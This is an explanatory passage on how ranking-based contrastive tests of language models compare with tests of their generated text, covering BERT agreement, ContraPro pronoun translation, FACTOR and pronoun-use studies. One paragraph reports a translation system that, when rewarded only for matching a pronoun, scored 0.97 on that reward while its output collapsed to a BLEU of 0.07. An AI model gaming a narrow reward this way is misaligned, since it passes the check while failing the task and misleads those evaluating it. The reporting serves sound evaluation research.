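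A ranking test can underestimate or overestimate how often BERT would write the correct verb form. For "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the original test tries only "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT fails on "like". The verbs BERT considers most probable there are "meet", "encounter" and "see", and it ranks the correct form of each one first. A test with these verbs would give BERT 100%, but sampling from them according to BERT's probabilities would produce the wrong form 22% of the time.

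The sampling method also affects the error rate. For one construction, Newman and colleagues calculated that sampling from BERT's full probability distribution would give a correct verb 91% of the time. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, which together make up 60% of the total probability, would raise this to 97%. Contrastive accuracy would be the same in both cases.

The weighted score works for agreement because a tester can list the forms of every verb. Even then, the model's most probable next word may not be on the list. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026), which compares three case forms of each noun, notes the same limitation. Testers can't list every possible wording of a fact or translation, so they have to let the model write.

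### Checking for the word in the output

*Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) turned existing contrastive sets into tests of generated text, to test translation systems that read whole documents. The system translates the source sentence together with the sentences before it. A program then marks the item correct if the translation contains the expected word and none of the wrong words from the corrupted variants, ignoring capitalization.

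For ContraPro, the German pronoun test, the expected word is "er", "sie" or "es" in the form the sentence requires. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt used the same procedure on the French counterpart of ContraPro. They compared a system trained on single sentences with three trained on documents, which came from web pages that exist in both languages, from back-translations, or from both. A back-translation for an English–German system is a German text that a machine has translated into English, so the machine produced only the English side.

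| Training documents | German, ranking | German, writing | French, ranking | French, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single sentences) | 50.0% | 33.2% | 71.6% | 22.5% |
| Web translations | 71.6% | 41.9% | 94.3% | 60.4% |
| Web translations and back-translations | 76.5% | 47.8% | 95.1% | 62.5% |
| Back-translations | 77.9% | 70.5% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

The ranking figures cover all the items, but the writing figures cover only those where the noun is in another sentence. Comparing the two columns for a language therefore doesn't show how much harder writing is than ranking, though comparisons within a column are sound. On the German items, the last two systems differ by 1.4 points in ranking and by almost 23 in writing, so a developer who relied on ranking would have seen no reason to prefer one over the other.

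Post and Junczys-Dowmunt traced the difference to the pronouns "sie" and "er". When the noun was in an earlier sentence, the system trained on both kinds of document wrote "es" correctly 94.3% of the time, but "sie" only 29.9% and "er" 20.7%. The system trained on back-translated documents scored 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8%. The weaker system apparently wrote "es" too often, perhaps because that pronoun is the most frequent of the three in the training data. Web documents may also contain machine translations, and if these were made sentence by sentence, many of their pronouns would be wrong.

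They then tested whether the gap arose because the systems were writing their own text. They gave each system the human translation up to the word before the pronoun and had it continue from there. The weaker system's score rose from 47.8% to 72.2%, while the stronger one's barely changed, from 70.5% to 71.1%. The systems now looked equal, as they had in ranking. This is strong evidence that the human text in a contrastive item can hide a weakness that appears when a system has to write the whole translation itself.

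#### What the search misses

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt note that the scoring rule penalizes a correct translation that omits the pronoun and credits a system for using the right pronoun to refer to something else. They trust only large differences between systems, and checking samples of the output supported those differences.

The rule can also mark a correct pronoun wrong when a system chooses a different but good noun. In one example, someone asks about a statue and hears that "it wasn't there". The expected word is "sie", because "Statue" is feminine. If a system called the statue "das Standbild", which is neuter, "es" would be correct, but the rule would reject it. Ignoring capital letters causes another problem, because the polite German word for "you" is "Sie". Taken literally, the rule would reject "Haben Sie ihn gesehen?" (have you seen it?) on an item where "ihn" is correct and "sie"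 is one of the wrong pronouns.

The search also rejects good synonyms, which probably explains part of the gap on ContraWSD, the word-sense set, where systems scored 97% to 98% by ranking and 71% to 78% by writing.

Searching a model's output for one word is an especially unreliable test if developers train the model to pass it. In *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Dhankhar, Gain and colleagues (2025) rewarded a system only for confidently writing the same pronoun as the human translation. Its average reward reached 0.97 out of 1, but its BLEU score fell to 0.07, so its output had almost nothing in common with the human translations. When they combined the pronoun reward with an estimate of overall quality, BLEU was 26.96. Anyone who reports a word search should also report a measure of the whole text.

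Researchers also turn generation tests into contrastive ones. The ctxPro test set was made to check generated translations for an expected phrase, and *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* makes contrastive items from it by replacing that phrase with other words. The replacements may not fit the sentence grammatically, so some corrupted variants may be easy to reject.

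### Ranking facts and writing them

The best evidence that a contrastive score can predict what a model writes comes from FACTOR, whose items each pair a true sentence from a document with false versions written by a language model. Muhlgay and colleagues compared GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B. The two models have nearly the same perplexity on Wikipedia, but OPT-66B has the higher FACTOR score.

Muhlgay and colleagues gave each model the opening of a document and the start of the test sentence, up to the point where the true and false versions diverge. In the judge's example, this might be "After completing his term, he". The model then continued the text freely. People marked each continuation as true or false about the fact in question, or as neutral if it didn't address the fact. For each model, the researchers drew 100 pairs it had ranked correctly and 100 it had ranked wrongly, with three continuations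 for each pair. They discarded 14.5% of the 1,200 continuations for faults such as bad formatting.

| Model | Ranking of the pair | Neutral | True | False | True, leaving out neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Correct | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | Wrong | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |
| OPT-66B | Correct | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | Wrong | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |

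Ranking predicted what the models wrote. Among continuations that addressed the fact, OPT-66B wrote the truth ten times as often on pairs it had ranked correctly as on pairs it had ranked incorrectly. After weighting the groups by how often each model ranks such pairs correctly, 38.8% of OPT-66B's relevant continuations were true, against 24.8% of GPT-J-6B's. FACTOR therefore put the two models in the right order, while perplexity slightly favored GPT-J-6B. The researchers compared only these two models, which they chose for their similar perplexity, so the result doesn't show how often FACTOR would beat perplexity in general.

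The same figures imply that both models ranked roughly 80% of individual pairs correctly. But even on those pairs, both models wrote a false statement about the fact more often than a true one, as in the earlier example of a model that ranks the right year first but usually writes a wrong one.

#### Answers that a model never writes

The gap between ranking and writing also depends on how the tester scores the options. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three instruction-tuned models with at most 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who made a vehicle or wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. For each question, they calculated the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. This is contrastive accuracy with the model's own wrong answers as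 the corrupted variants.

The scoring methods included the probability that the model would write the answer, the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and a probe trained on its internal activations. The probability of "True" always ranked answers better than the probability of writing them, and the probe ranked them better still.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. BMW has an engine with the same code, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. It never wrote the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98, the same as for the wrong answer "BMW Group". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

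Across the three models, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one on 9% of questions even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 samples. This can hardly happen when answers are scored by how likely the model is to write them, since an answer missing from that many samples usually has a very low probability. A tester who wants to predict what a model will write should therefore score each answer by its probability after the question, worded as users would ask it. Probing a model or asking it whether an answer is correct can show that it has stored a fact, but it may still not state that fact.

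### The same items tested both ways

The most direct comparison on large language models concerns pronouns. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use a person's stated pronouns ("he", "she", "they" or the newer "xe"). They converted three existing test sets so that each could test both ranking and writing, then ran both versions on six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families.

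The ranking and writing versions disagreed on 20.2% of items. A typical item in the fixed-template set gives Reise's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs, describes Reise as very stoic, and leaves a gap before "rarely showed any emotion". In the writing version, the model continues the text from the gap. The Matthews correlation between the two results, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.05 to 0.18. Some of these values are low because a model passed nearly every item in one version, which leaves little variation to correlate. Mixtral-8x22B, for example, ranked "xe" correctly every time.

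Agreement was much better on another set, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. Subramonian and colleagues made the ranking items in this set from text the model had written, replacing the first pronoun with each alternative. They conclude that models are unlikely to write the sentences in the fixed templates, which fits the finding by Vamvas and Sennrich. But the better agreement partly results from how the items were made. Each item compares pronouns at the same position in the same sentence where the model had just chosen one, so the results can differ only because of chance in the sampling or because of the words that follow.

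The writing version had its own faults. A program marked each continuation by its first pronoun, which might refer to someone else, and it missed errors later in the text. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or the occupation, which a test that counts only wrong pronouns treats as success. Llama-3.1-70B avoided pronouns particularly with "xe".

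*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) compares models' rankings of plain statements with their answers to prompts, and finds that the two diverge systematically with model size and with training after the initial stage on raw text. The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B fits this pattern, since the two methods gave opposite rankings.

### Choosing the test

Subramonian and colleagues advise matching the test to the way people will use the model. A speech recognizer may use a language model only to choose among transcripts that another program has proposed, and in that case contrastive accuracy measures nearly the same task that the product performs. Reading a probability can even work better than generating text. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), models ranked real outcomes in four domains more accurately when the researchers read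 a decision probability directly than when the models first wrote out their reasons.

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which of several given texts a model will choose | Contrastive pairs like the texts it will rank |
| How a model copes with text it would not write, such as a user's half-finished translation | Contrastive pairs from human-written text |
| Whether a model has learned a rare construction | Contrastive pairs, because free text may never contain it |
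| How often a model makes an error in its own text | Generated text, with people checking a sample |
| Which of many versions of a model to examine further | Contrastive pairs from machine-generated text, then generated text for the best few |

Generated text takes a lot of work to check. More than half of the continuations in the FACTOR experiment did not mention the fact under test, even though each began just before the point where the fact appeared in the original text. Contrastive pairs cover those cases, so the two kinds of test work best on the same items.

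A tester can check how well a contrastive set predicts a model's writing by running a small version of the FACTOR experiment. The tester takes 100 pairs that the model passed and 100 that it failed, has the model continue from the words before each edit, and asks people to mark whether the error appears. If errors are much more common after failed pairs, the score predicts something about the model's writing, but if they are about equally common, the score doesn't help predict how often the model will make that error. The result applies to one model and one way of picking tokens, so the tester should repeat the check after switching to a distilled or newly tuned version.
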